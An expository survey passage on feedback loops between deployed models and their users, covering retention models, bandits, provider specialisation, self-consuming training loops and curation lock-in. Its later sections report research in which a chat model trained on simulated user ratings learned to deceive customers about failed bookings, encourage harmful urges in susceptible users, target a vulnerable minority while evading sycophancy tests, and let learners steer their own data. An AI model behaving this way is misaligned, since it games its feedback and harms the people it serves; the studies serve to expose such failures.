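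Nobody has measured the sensitivities these conditions require. Even for the KL condition, a company would need to release two assistants to comparable groups of people, wait for the people to adjust, and then ask both groups to rate the same responses to the same prompts. The difference in ratings, divided by the difference between the assistants, would give only a lower bound on ε_r, because another pair of assistants might produce a larger effect.

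## Models of which users stay and which leave

The sensitivity ε in the convergence theorems limits how far the prompts can shift after a release, but the theorems don't model which users change or why. Models of user retention specify how users behave, for example by leaving after poor service, attracting others like themselves, or switching to a rival. With these rules, one can calculate whether a group of users remains after retraining and what a company could do to keep it.

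### Leaving after poor service

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, divide a service's users into groups that the company cannot identify. Let Uₜ(g) be the number of users in group g in round t, Rₜ(g) the group's average loss under the deployed model, and b(g) the number of newcomers per round. Then

Uₜ₊₁(g) = Uₜ(g) · ν(Rₜ(g)) + b(g),

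where the retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay at a given loss. The company trains each new model on its current users, so larger groups count for more. Unlike a distribution map, this rule has memory, because the size of a group depends on every model its members have put up with.

In one of their examples, the model is a single number θ. One group wants −1, the other wants +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. Equal groups lead to θ = 0, where both have a loss of 1. Now suppose that the +1 group has U + δ members and the other U − δ, with δ small. Retraining moves θ to δ/U, which lowers the larger group's loss by about 2δ/U and raises the other's by the same amount. In the next round, the surplus δ becomes

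[ ν(1) + 2·|ν′(1)| ] · δ,

where ν′ is the slope of ν. The first term is the part of the surplus that would have stayed anyway, and the second is the extra members who stay because the model has moved towards them. With ν(R) = e^(−R), the bracket is 3/e, or 1.10, so any imbalance grows by about 10 per cent a round. (In the terms of the earlier two-group example, the long-run reaction s is 1.16, just above the threshold.) The model ends at +1 or −1. The favoured group then has no reason to leave and keeps growing, while 98 per cent of the other group's members leave each round.

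Slower churn doesn't stop the surplus from growing. With ν(R) = e^(−cR), the bracket is (1 + 2c)/e^c, which is above 1 for every positive c below about 1.26. At c = 0.1, when 90 per cent of each group stays from one round to the next, the surplus still grows by 9 per cent a round, because small differences in retention accumulate over the many rounds that people stay. At c = 1.5 the surplus shrinks, because so many people leave each round that newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, make up most of the users.

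If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best model matches the larger group's preference as soon as the groups are unequal, and no retention function makes the balance between them stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier whose users left in proportion to its error rate. When trained to minimize average loss, the classifier started with similar, high accuracy for both groups, but in most runs its accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds.

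### Training for the worst-served group

One remedy is to minimise the model's loss on the worst mix of users within a set distance of the current mix. If the distance is large enough, one of those mixes consists entirely of the worst-served group, so the loss on the worst mix is at least as high as that group's loss. Keeping the worst-mix loss low therefore limits the loss for every group above a certain size. The company doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only how small the smallest might be. The method sets a threshold, ignores every example with a loss below it, and minimises the squared amount by which the other losses exceed it.

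In the example with −1 and +1, training for the worst-served group gives θ = 0 whatever the group sizes. Both groups then keep the same fraction of their members, and with ν(R) = e^(−R) one group's surplus shrinks to 37 per cent of its size each round. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share stays above a floor if its loss stays low enough. For example, suppose no group keeps more than 90 per cent of its members per round. A group that supplies 30 per cent of the newcomers and starts with more than 20 per cent of users then stays above 20 per cent as long as it keeps at least 85 per cent of its members each round. A company would find this hard to check, since it doesn't know the groups or the retention function.

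Worst-case training can also retain fewer users than average-loss training. If the −1 group makes up 90 per cent of users, average-loss training sets θ to −0.8 and keeps 87 per cent of all users that round. Training for the worst-served group sets θ to 0 and keeps 37 per cent. A company that must use the same θ for everyone and cares only about its number of users therefore has no reason to protect the minority.

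The majority lost much less from worst-case training in the researchers' study of text autocompletion, an early test on language software. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on a corpus of 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. African-American English made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 per cent of the training data, and the researchers used both average and worst-case training at each share, producing ten systems. They assigned 50 Mechanical Turk workers to each pairing of system and dialect, 1,000 in all. Each worker retyped ten tweets in the assigned dialect with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers interpolated between the five shares and used the answers to simulate the retention rule over time. Worst-case training raised the minority dialect's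 median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight fall for the majority.

No worker actually left, and the researchers did not retrain any system on those who said they would stay. The workers also copied tweets in a dialect that may not have been their own. A bigram model is so limited that improving predictions for one dialect easily worsens them for the other, so the weighting matters more than it would for a modern language model. The study also found that satisfaction did not always match loss. Under worst-case training, the minority was happier than the majority, apparently because people valued help with slang more than help with common words.

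Worst-case training now exists for large models too. In work on distributionally robust fine-tuning, Mandal and colleagues trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on one collection of human feedback and tested them on others. The robust versions did better on average, most clearly on reasoning. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that computes a separate loss for each group's preferences and trains on the worst weighting of those losses. Neither study includes users who leave between rounds, but the laboratory experiment in the next section does.

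Like any reweighting, worst-case training can help an assistant only where prompts compete for model capacity or some have too few ratings. It also treats prompts that no answer satisfies, such as requests for next week's lottery numbers, the same way as prompts from a neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that an adversary can create high-loss examples that look just like those of a minority group.

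### One person, many topics

The retention rule gives each person one group and one loss, but someone may ask an assistant about code in the morning and a lease in the afternoon. To see what difference this makes, suppose that each person in the −1 and +1 example sends a fraction m of prompts of their main kind and the rest of the other kind, and decides whether to stay by their average loss over both. A surplus of one sort of person then shifts the prompt mix by a factor of 2m − 1 less, and each person reacts to the resulting change in θ by the same factor less. The surplus therefore becomes

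[ ν(1) + 2·(2m − 1)²·|ν′(1)| ] · δ.

With ν(R) = e^(−R), the balance becomes stable once people send about 4 per cent of their prompts on the other topic. With ν(R) = e^(−cR), 15 per cent is enough for any c. Mixed interests therefore make a loop much more stable, provided that people who leave stop using the assistant for every topic.

If people instead keep using the assistant but stop asking about the topic it fails on, each topic behaves like a separate group, and the mixture gives no protection. This seems easy for people to do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of active users of chat assistants, found that more than four in five used at least two platforms, and it describes the barriers to switching as negligible. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) assumes instead that each user picks the one provider that is best over all their interests. Both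 kinds of user probably exist, and a company could tell them apart by whether an account drops one topic or becomes inactive.

People also often stay after a bad answer and rephrase the question. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) studies a recommender that risks losing a user with each suggestion, and shows that the best policy must eventually stop exploring and act greedily. The paper does not model users who stay after a suggestion they dislike, and leaves that case to future work.

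### Satisfied users who attract others like them

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, newcomers arrive at a fixed rate however good the service is. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, let past successes determine who arrives. A platform offers each new user one of several options without knowing which the user wants. An unwanted option always fails, and a wanted option succeeds at its own fixed rate. Let S(a) be the number of past successes of option a plus its initial popularity. The probability that the next user wants a is

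S(a)^ρ / Σ S(b)^ρ, summed over all options b,

where ρ measures how strongly success attracts similar people. At ρ = 0 the past has no effect. At ρ = 1 the process resembles an urn in which each success adds one ball of that option's colour.

The platform's regret is how many fewer successes it gets than a platform that offers the best option from the start. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) offers the option whose estimated success rate, plus a bonus for uncertainty, is highest. In an ordinary bandit problem, its regret after T users is on the order of ln T. But here, when a user rejects the best option because they wanted something else, UCB lowers its estimate of that option and offers it less. Meanwhile, other options succeed and bring in people who want those. Shah and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, the best option never succeeds, so expected regret grows in proportion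 to T.

More exploration doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the platform makes random offers for a while and then commits to the apparent winner, an option that is lucky early on attracts users who want it and so keeps succeeding. The proposed alternative, balanced exploration, always offers the option with the fewest successes so far. Once every option has reached a set number of successes, slightly more than ln T, the platform commits to the one that needed the fewest offers. Keeping the successes level makes the comparison fair because roughly equal numbers of users want each option.

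| Attraction ρ | UCB | Random offers, then commit | Balanced exploration | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ln T | ln T | about ln T | ln T |
| Between 0 and 1 | T | at least T^(1−ρ)·(ln T)^(ρ/(1−ρ)) | about T^(1−ρ)·(ln T)^ρ | T^(1−ρ)·(ln T)^ρ |
| 1 | T | at least a power of T | about (ln T)² | (ln T)² |
| Above 1 | T | T | about (ln T)^ρ | (ln T)^ρ |

Even balanced exploration has a lasting drawback, because successes with inferior options keep attracting users who want those options. Suppose ρ = 1 and exploration ends with 50 successes for each of two options, the better of which succeeds half the time. The platform must then serve about 1,000 more users before nine in ten want the better option. A variant that drops weak options early achieves the lowest possible regret, but it requires ρ and the initial popularities as inputs. In simulations it was also sensitive to its settings,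 while plain balanced exploration was robust.

An assistant differs from this platform because a prompt usually states what the person wants, so a failed answer about code is evidence about the assistant's code rather than the user's preferences. Shah and colleagues' model fits better when the prompt leaves a preference unstated, such as whether someone likes blunt or gentle criticism. An assistant can also answer different prompts differently, so it need not commit to one option. The benchmark in the model does commit to one, and it succeeds by changing who arrives, until almost everyone wants the best option and people who wanted anything else have stopped coming.

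The model also assumes that each user comes once and that the effect of a success never fades. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) considers people who each make a short series of choices, such as repeat users of an AI. Each person has reason to experiment within their own series, but the population still typically explores too little, and regret grows linearly. Repeat users therefore don't remove the need for a company to explore deliberately, although in this model the users make the choices and their arrival doesn't depend on past success. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lets people enter and leave, and scores each option by its total reward to those present. Arrivals can then change which option is best, but only if people's preferences differ.

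### Moving to a rival

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) lets users who leave go to another provider, whereas in the models so far they disappear. Each group of users divides its use among several services and shifts towards the ones that suit it, and each provider retrains on the users it has. In the paper's example, if one language model is good at creative tasks and another at homework questions, each may receive more of the prompts it already handles well.

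The analysis tracks the total loss,

Σ β(g) · a(g,j) · R(g,j), summed over groups g and providers j,

where β(g) is the size of group g, a(g,j) the share of its use that goes to provider j, and R(g,j) its loss there. Total loss can't rise when a group moves to a better service, nor when a provider fits its current users better, so it acts like height for a ball rolling downhill. Once every provider has fitted its users, the total loss is a concave function of the shares. Its minima therefore lie at the corners, where each group uses a single provider. A group can stay divided only if every provider it uses is already as good for it as possible.

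Adding a second provider changes the two-group example of brief (θ = 0) and detailed (θ = 1) answers. Suppose that both providers start near θ = ½, and that in each round people multiply their use of a provider by e^(−γR), where R is their loss there, and then rescale the shares to add up to 1. If a provider has a slight excess of one group, the excess grows by a factor of about 1 + γ/2 each round. The point θ = ½, which was stable with a single provider when people reacted weakly enough, is therefore unstable with two for any γ above zero, and each provider ends up serving one group perfectly. People whose departure appears as a loss in one company's log may be better served where they went.

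The process can also settle on an arrangement with a higher total loss than necessary. Suppose there are two providers and three groups, which make up 45, 45 and 10 per cent of users and prefer the values 0, 1 and 5. In the best arrangement, one provider chooses 0.5 and serves the two large groups, the other chooses 5 and serves the smallest, and the total loss is 0.23. In another stable arrangement, one provider chooses 0 and serves the first group, while the other chooses 1.73 and serves the remaining two. The total loss is then 1.31, most of it borne by the smallest group. Dean and colleagues found in simulations that adding providers lowered the total loss but left some groups worse off.

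For assistants, the weakest assumption is that one model must compromise between groups. If a single policy gives the best possible answer to every prompt, a provider can serve everyone without specialising. Companies also sell more than one model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites ranges such as Anthropic's Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which let one company serve both users who value speed and users who value depth. The assumption about people is easier to defend, because the groups can be kinds of task. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) note that all the data in their version could come from one person who sends different tasks to different services. They also let people choose at random some of the time, and prove that the process still converges. Random choices also help to preserve common support.

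*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models people who, out of habit, use a favourite provider with a fixed probability and otherwise use the one that serves them best. If that probability is at least one half, there are markets in which a provider fits its loyal users perfectly and is arbitrarily bad for everyone else, even though some model would be good for everybody. The provider never finds that model because it never sees the other people's data.

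One proposed remedy is for a provider to collect questions from the whole population, ask its rivals for answers, and train on those answers too. A test used census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, with five simulated providers predicting who had a job. One provider's accuracy rose from about 60 to 78 per cent, within about a percentage point of a model trained on everyone. As few as 50 answers from rivals gave most of the gain. The theory covers only convex losses and linear predictors, although a small neural network behaved similarly.

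Narang and colleagues compare this with training language models on the outputs of stronger ones. A company training an assistant can get answers from a rival's model, but it still has to find the missing questions, perhaps on public forums. The proof also assumes that the rivals' answers come from a single snapshot. The researchers warn that the process may become unstable if providers keep copying one another as they retrain.

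Providers in these models specialise without meaning to, but they might also do so on purpose. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) studies providers that maximise their share of users, where a person whom several providers serve correctly picks one of them at random. A provider therefore gains more users by being right where its rivals are wrong than by being right where they are too. The amount of data also matters, though Dean and colleagues leave it out. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a provider's stock of useful data grows with the text it generates for users and loses value as their questions change. If extra use improves the model enough to attract much more use, one provider takes the whole market. If this effect is below a threshold, several providers coexist.

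The present market has features of both outcomes. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a study of American adults who know of these products, describes separate contests for particular tasks and groups of users, with ChatGPT leading most of them. Among businesses, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Harvey, a legal AI platform built on OpenAI's models, added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025. In Harvey's tests, Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. Such differences fit the theory of specialisation, but they could equally come from the companies' choices of training data and research priorities, without any effect from users switching models.

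## Training loops run in the laboratory

Like the retention models in the previous section, laboratory experiments have to simulate users, but they train actual networks, which fit their data imperfectly and use the same weights for every prompt. An effect in such an experiment can come from the simulated users, the training method, or both.

### Separating learning from steering

To separate learning from steering, the two routes to a better score that the first section described, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner score a new model twice, once on the data that the old model brought about and once on the data that it brings about itself. When policy π′ replaces policy π, the change in the objective is the sum of

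learning = V(π′, d(π)) − V(π, d(π))

and

steering = V(π′, d(π′)) − V(π′, d(π)).

In the first section's example, an assistant gets worse at law and drives away most people with legal questions, yet its average rises from 0.65 to 0.84. On the old mix of half code and half law, the new version would have averaged 0.60, so learning contributes −0.05 and steering +0.24. If the release also changes people's ratings, the steering term includes that change.

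Ordinary retraining maximises only the learning term, and on the old log it would not select this version. It can still make the steering term positive, but only as a by-product. To show that a training method favours models that steer, an experiment has to compare it with a method that cannot detect the benefit of steering.

### Selection among several models

Before chat assistants were in wide use, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change their own inputs, an effect they named in the title of their paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Shah and colleagues had studied how a platform could exploit such shifts, whereas Krueger and colleagues wanted to prevent learners from exploiting them. A learner has an incentive to cause a shift whenever the shift would improve its performance. The incentive stays hidden if the learner behaves as though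 it did not exist, usually because the training signal doesn't reflect the benefit. Krueger and colleagues built two small problems, which they call unit tests, to check whether an algorithm keeps the incentive hidden.

In the supervised test, a model predicts two random numbers with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. Whenever its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number's variance falls to zero on the next step. If both variances are otherwise 1, predicting zero for both numbers gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the average loss to about 2.25 at first, but it falls to about 1.25 once the data change. The higher prediction fits the data worse, which adds 0.25 to the loss, but steering the data reduces the loss by 1.

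Plain gradient descent passes this test. Each update uses the loss on the current step, which always pulls the second prediction back towards zero. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning in which an outer loop adjusts the learning process. Several learners train in parallel, and after each interval the outer loop overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. A learner whose second prediction happens to exceed 0.5 soon has a lower loss than the others, so the outer loop copies it. In large populations the learners often failed the test, although the loss function and the gradient updates had not changed.

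The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Constant cooperation averages 0 per step, and constant defection averages −0.5. The agent trains only on its immediate reward, so it should learn to defect, and it did when trained with a standard policy-gradient method. When an outer loop was added, it often learned to cooperate, especially if the population was large or the outer loop acted frequently.

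An algorithm can fail even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, again when trained only on immediate reward. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its estimates credit its current cooperation with the good situation that its earlier cooperation created.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage over the others. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without an outer loop, but with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to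 20 per cent of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation, which modelled a news recommender. Showing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. Population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster, and it also changed the audience faster and shifted readers' interests further. Among runs with the same accuracy, it caused more shift above 60 per cent accuracy and less below, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the shift. The simulation's rules guaranteed some shift, so the evidence is the difference that the outer loop made.

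These experiments did not use language models, and the largest network had one layer, but the mechanism also applies to language models. Suppose a company gives several candidate assistants to separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction in the final week. This selection adds an outer loop, even if the company fine-tuned each candidate in the ordinary way. A candidate that drives off demanding users in the first week may win, because they are no longer there to rate it poorly. The counterpart of context swapping would be to move users between candidates during the trial, so that no candidate keeps the audience it has shaped.

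### A shift that follows a schedule

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, ran a retraining loop with language models and two groups of prompts. In their main task, the model continues news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. The first dataset contains 2,000 left-leaning and 3,000 right-leaning examples written by people. In each later round, the current model writes continuations for 5,000 fresh prompts, and the next model trains to imitate them. The left-leaning share of the prompts falls from 40 to 22 per cent over three rounds, which simulates users leaving because the model serves them badly.

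The bias score is the share of continuations that a separate classifier labels as right-leaning on a balanced test set of 1,000 articles. An unbiased model would score about 0.5. Wang and colleagues also ran the loop with the original human continuations and the same falling share, to separate the effect of the shift from that of model-written text. They trained each new model either from the previous one (incremental fine-tuning) or from the base model (retraining). The table gives their results for Llama3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It also includes the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which was 0.582 at the start.

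| Training | Continuations | Bias at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MMLU after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Human | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| Incremental | Model-written | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 | 0.565 |
| From the base model | Human | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 | 0.584 |
| From the base model | Model-written | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.566 |

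With incremental fine-tuning, bias rose by 0.155 on model-written text and by 0.039 on human text. If the effects of the falling share and of model-written text add, the falling share accounts for about a quarter of the rise. Retraining from the base model limits the damage because earlier errors reach the new model only through the data, whereas incremental fine-tuning also keeps them in the weights. The text became less fluent in both loops that used model-written data, but MMLU scores fell by less than two points, so a company watching only general benchmarks would have seen little of the change in political lean.

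Another of their experiments suggests that the falling share mattered even less. For Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the bias score rose from 0.580 to 0.740 with the falling share and to 0.746 with the left-leaning share held at 40 per cent. The standard error of such a score on 1,000 test articles is about 0.014, so these two results are indistinguishable. When the model answered the same prompts in every round, the score reached only 0.706. Wang and colleagues compare the falling share mainly with this last condition and conclude that feedback from users accelerates the rise in bias. But those two runs also differ in whether the prompts are fresh, and the fixed-share run, which uses fresh prompts too, shows the same acceleration.

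This agrees with the invariance result, in which a flexible enough model gives the same answer to a prompt however common the prompt is. That result does not explain why bias rises at a fixed share. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would not become more biased by imitating its own output, so the rise must come from imperfect training. The test may also contribute, because the model always generates its most probable continuation, which may turn a slight preference in the probabilities into a much larger one in the text.

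Wang and colleagues describe a general version of the loop in which each group's share of the prompts depends on how well the model scores for that group. In their main experiments, however, they cut the left-leaning share on a fixed schedule, so it would have fallen even if the model had continued those prompts perfectly. The experiment therefore tests how a shift in prompts affects a model but cannot show whether a model causes the shift, and it has no steering term to measure. Replacing the schedule with measured scores would close the loop, but researchers would still have to invent the rule that turns scores into departures. Wang and colleagues say they chose a controlled setting because data on real users' responses are inaccessible.

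In mathematics, the loop appeared to become fairer because the gap in accuracy between the two groups, easy and hard problems, narrowed, but overall accuracy fell too. The share of hard problems fell from 40 to 20 per cent over five rounds. This shift towards easy problems slowed the decline in accuracy in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped it up in one with 7 billion. The researchers tentatively attribute this difference to larger models being more sensitive to changes in their training data.

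The training method also matters. All the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates its predecessor's answers and nobody rates them. In a preliminary experiment with direct preference optimisation, Wang and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by fluency alone. Bias did not rise, and with incremental fine-tuning and the falling share it went from 0.631 to 0.613 over three rounds, while the fluency score improved from 2.28 to 2.50 out of 3. A company that trains on its users' ratings runs a loop closer to this one, although users rate answers on much more than fluency.

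### Sampling more answers to scarce prompts

To counter the rise in bias, Wang and colleagues sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and select more answers from the shrinking group. The score is a weighted sum of the answer's fluency and its similarity to the human continuation. Similarity counts as +1 if it is high enough and −1 otherwise, and it has three times the weight of fluency.

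In the last round, 3,900 prompts are right-leaning and 1,100 left-leaning. Under the published formulas, the model writes four answers to each right-leaning prompt and seven to each left-leaning one, and the training set takes 2,075 examples from the right-leaning group and 2,925 from the left-leaning group. The right-leaning examples are each the best answer to a different prompt, while the left-leaning ones are the two best answers to every prompt plus 725 more. The left-leaning share is therefore 59 per cent of the training data, compared with 22 per cent of the prompts.

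This remedy gave the lowest bias of the five methods tested on the news task. Methods that also scored several answers but did not favour the shrinking group did worse. A company with a chat log would find the remedy hard to copy, because it would have to know which group each prompt belongs to and would have no human answers to compare with the model's. It also couldn't multiply prompts that nobody sends. In another task, the share of creative-writing prompts fell from 20 per cent to zero, leaving none to sample.

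A simpler remedy is accumulation, which keeps the data from every earlier round, including the original human text. On the news task, it slowed the rise in bias and the loss of fluency without reversing either. By the third round, the human examples made up only a quarter of the pool. On the creative-writing task, accumulation worked about as well as training on human text throughout, and better than the reweighted sampling.

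When another model wrote half of the new continuations, bias still climbed, but more slowly. When the model wrote only a fifth of its own training data, bias jumped in the first round and then drifted down slightly. These results suggest that a model reinforces its own tendencies most strongly when it trains mainly on its own output.

### Curation and lock-in

Wei and colleagues study a loop in which people select some of the model's outputs for the next round of training. Meanwhile, the people's taste, a vector w, drifts towards the newest model's output at the rate β, as in the first section. The reward of an output is the product of w and the output's feature vector, so people prefer outputs whose features point in the direction of their taste.

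In each round, people see K outputs from the current model p and keep one. They keep an output x with a probability proportional to exp(κ·r(x)), where κ measures how sharply they distinguish good from bad. The curation operator H(x) is the average factor by which this selection multiplies the probability of x:

p_next(x) = p(x) · H(x).

H is above 1 for the best-liked outputs and below 1 for the least-liked. Suppose the model produces A and B equally often, the reward for A is higher by 0.1, and κ = 5. If people choose between two outputs at a time, A's share rises from 50 to 56 per cent in one round. If they choose from very many, it rises to 62 per cent, and H becomes exp(κ·r(x)) divided by its average over the model's outputs. KL fine-tuning gives the same formula when the previous release is the reference and the KL weight is 1/κ. Repeated curation therefore behaves like fine-tuning in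 which the reference is updated each round, so small advantages in reward compound.

Preferences compound faster when taste drifts. Suppose A and B have unrelated features, taste starts at 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and β is 0.1. After five rounds of choosing from many outputs, A makes up 99 per cent of the output, compared with 92 per cent if taste stays fixed. As the loop continues, taste approaches 1 for A and 0 for B.

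Most of the gain in average reward comes from the change in taste. The reward starts at 0.5 and approaches 1. A model that produced only A would earn 0.55 under the original taste, so learning accounts for 0.05 of the gain and steering for 0.45. Nobody optimised for steering, since each round trains only on what people currently choose. A company that tracked average ratings would still see them nearly double.

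Wei and colleagues prove that without outside data, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and taste matches it exactly. A model that starts close enough to such an equilibrium converges to it if no other output has the same features. The proof covers only the last stage of the process, because for outputs with unrelated features it requires the favoured one to start with more than 87.5 per cent of the probability. If two outputs have identical features, curation can't separate them and any mixture of the two can persist, so lock-in means convergence on one type of output, not necessarily on one text or image.

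The theory does not include prompts. It represents the model as a single distribution over outputs, like an assistant that answers the same question again and again. It can describe how taste and answers reinforce each other, but not who uses the assistant or what they ask.

### How much reference data is enough

Reference data are examples from outside the loop, such as human text, that the developer adds in every round. If a share λ of the training data is curated model output and the remaining 1 − λ is reference data, each output keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability, so nothing in the reference data can disappear. As an earlier section described, fresh human text provably keeps repeated imitation close to the human distribution. Curation makes it harder to keep the model close to the reference because people's choices push it away in every round.

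Wei and colleagues prove that if λ is small enough, the loop has a single equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Their condition is extremely conservative, requiring λ to be below about one in ten billion when κ = 5. In the example with A and B and an evenly split reference, direct calculation shows that the even split is the only equilibrium, and is stable, when λ is below 2/7, which means reference data must make up a little over 71 per cent. If reference data make up half, A's share ends at 73 or 27 per cent, depending on which output started with the advantage.

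The main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, an image generator produced 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on those. Users who initially wanted only aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10 to over 95 per cent, and users who wanted only cats shifted the generator towards cats. When nine tenths of the training images came from the balanced original collection, the classes stayed nearly equal whatever the users initially preferred.

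These runs show strong selection but provide little evidence about changing taste. With β = 0.01, taste can move at most 18 per cent of the way to a new position in 20 rounds, and these users already wanted one class exclusively. Wei and colleagues found that the taste vector evolved similarly at every mixing ratio, and concluded that the ratio, not taste, drove the change in output. The experiment therefore mostly shows the model learning users' taste, rather than the steering described in the theory. The stabilising effect of the reference data also follows almost directly from arithmetic. If nine tenths of the training set is reference data with equal classes, aeroplanes cannot exceed 19 per cent of the set. If half is reference data, the limit is 55 per cent, and the experiment settled at around 50.

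A developer can choose reference data to protect particular classes at low cost. Wei and colleagues require each of four image classes to keep a share of at least 8 per cent, and assign higher costs to rarer classes. Their method turns the choice of data into a linear program, a standard problem with fast solvers.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Protected classes at the end |
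|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Equal classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Chosen by the linear program | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The program achieves this by using almost the whole reference budget on the protected classes. Five of the other six get no reference images, so their survival depends on users' choices. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which classes deserve protection.

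Text was harder to control. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an early language model of 124 million parameters, on news stories in four categories. Without reference data, users who preferred sport raised its share above 90 per cent in ten rounds. But GPT-2 produced unequal categories even when it trained only on balanced reference data, and its world news reached only 37.5 per cent of the share the theory predicts. The researchers adjusted the linear program for this shortfall and aimed for 15 per cent world news. They got 14 per cent, compared with 12 per cent from a balanced reference set of the same size, but the adjusted set cost a third more. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will reproduce the proportions in its training data.

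### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a language model can manipulate users without any change in the prompt distribution. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already undergone safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then fine-tuned the chat model on these examples with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate ratings like these instead of comparisons.

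The conversations started from about 128,000 situations of four kinds, which another model had written in advance. In the first, people talk to a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking or gambling. In the second, they ask for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returns an error that they can't see. In the third, they ask for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

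Within a few rounds, the model learned to exploit each situation. It encouraged people in therapy to act on harmful urges and in one example gave advice on stealing medicine to pay for gambling. It told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the risks of harmful actions, making people more likely to take them, and it agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

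By the earlier definitions, all of this is learning. The pool of openings and the instructions to the simulated users stayed the same in every round, so d(π) was constant. In the conversations about harmful choices, the model did influence what a simulated person did next, but that influence ended with the conversation. Williams and colleagues distinguish "feedback gaming", which exploits flaws in people's ratings, from tampering, which changes how people form their ratings. Their experiment shows that ordinary optimisation of a flawed reward can produce manipulation without any feedback between releases.

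### Targeting a susceptible minority

Most people who discuss an addiction with a chatbot would presumably not reward it for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into "gameable" users, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others who gave low ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave appropriately with the rest.

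The invariance result explains why the rarity of susceptible users gives so little protection. If the text of a conversation shows that a user is susceptible, the best answer to that user doesn't depend on how many such users there are. The selection rule may even over-represent them. If the susceptible 2 per cent gave all the highest ratings, they would supply up to 32 per cent of the thumbs-up examples, because only 6.25 per cent of all conversations become thumbs-up examples.

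Williams and colleagues also gave susceptible users and other users identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the later conversation. The model then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others. When a model cannot tell users apart, the proportion of susceptible users does matter, because encouragement that pleases them lowers ratings from everyone else. More information about each user, such as a stored memory of past conversations, can therefore make targeted manipulation easier to learn.

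Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

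### Safety data and filters

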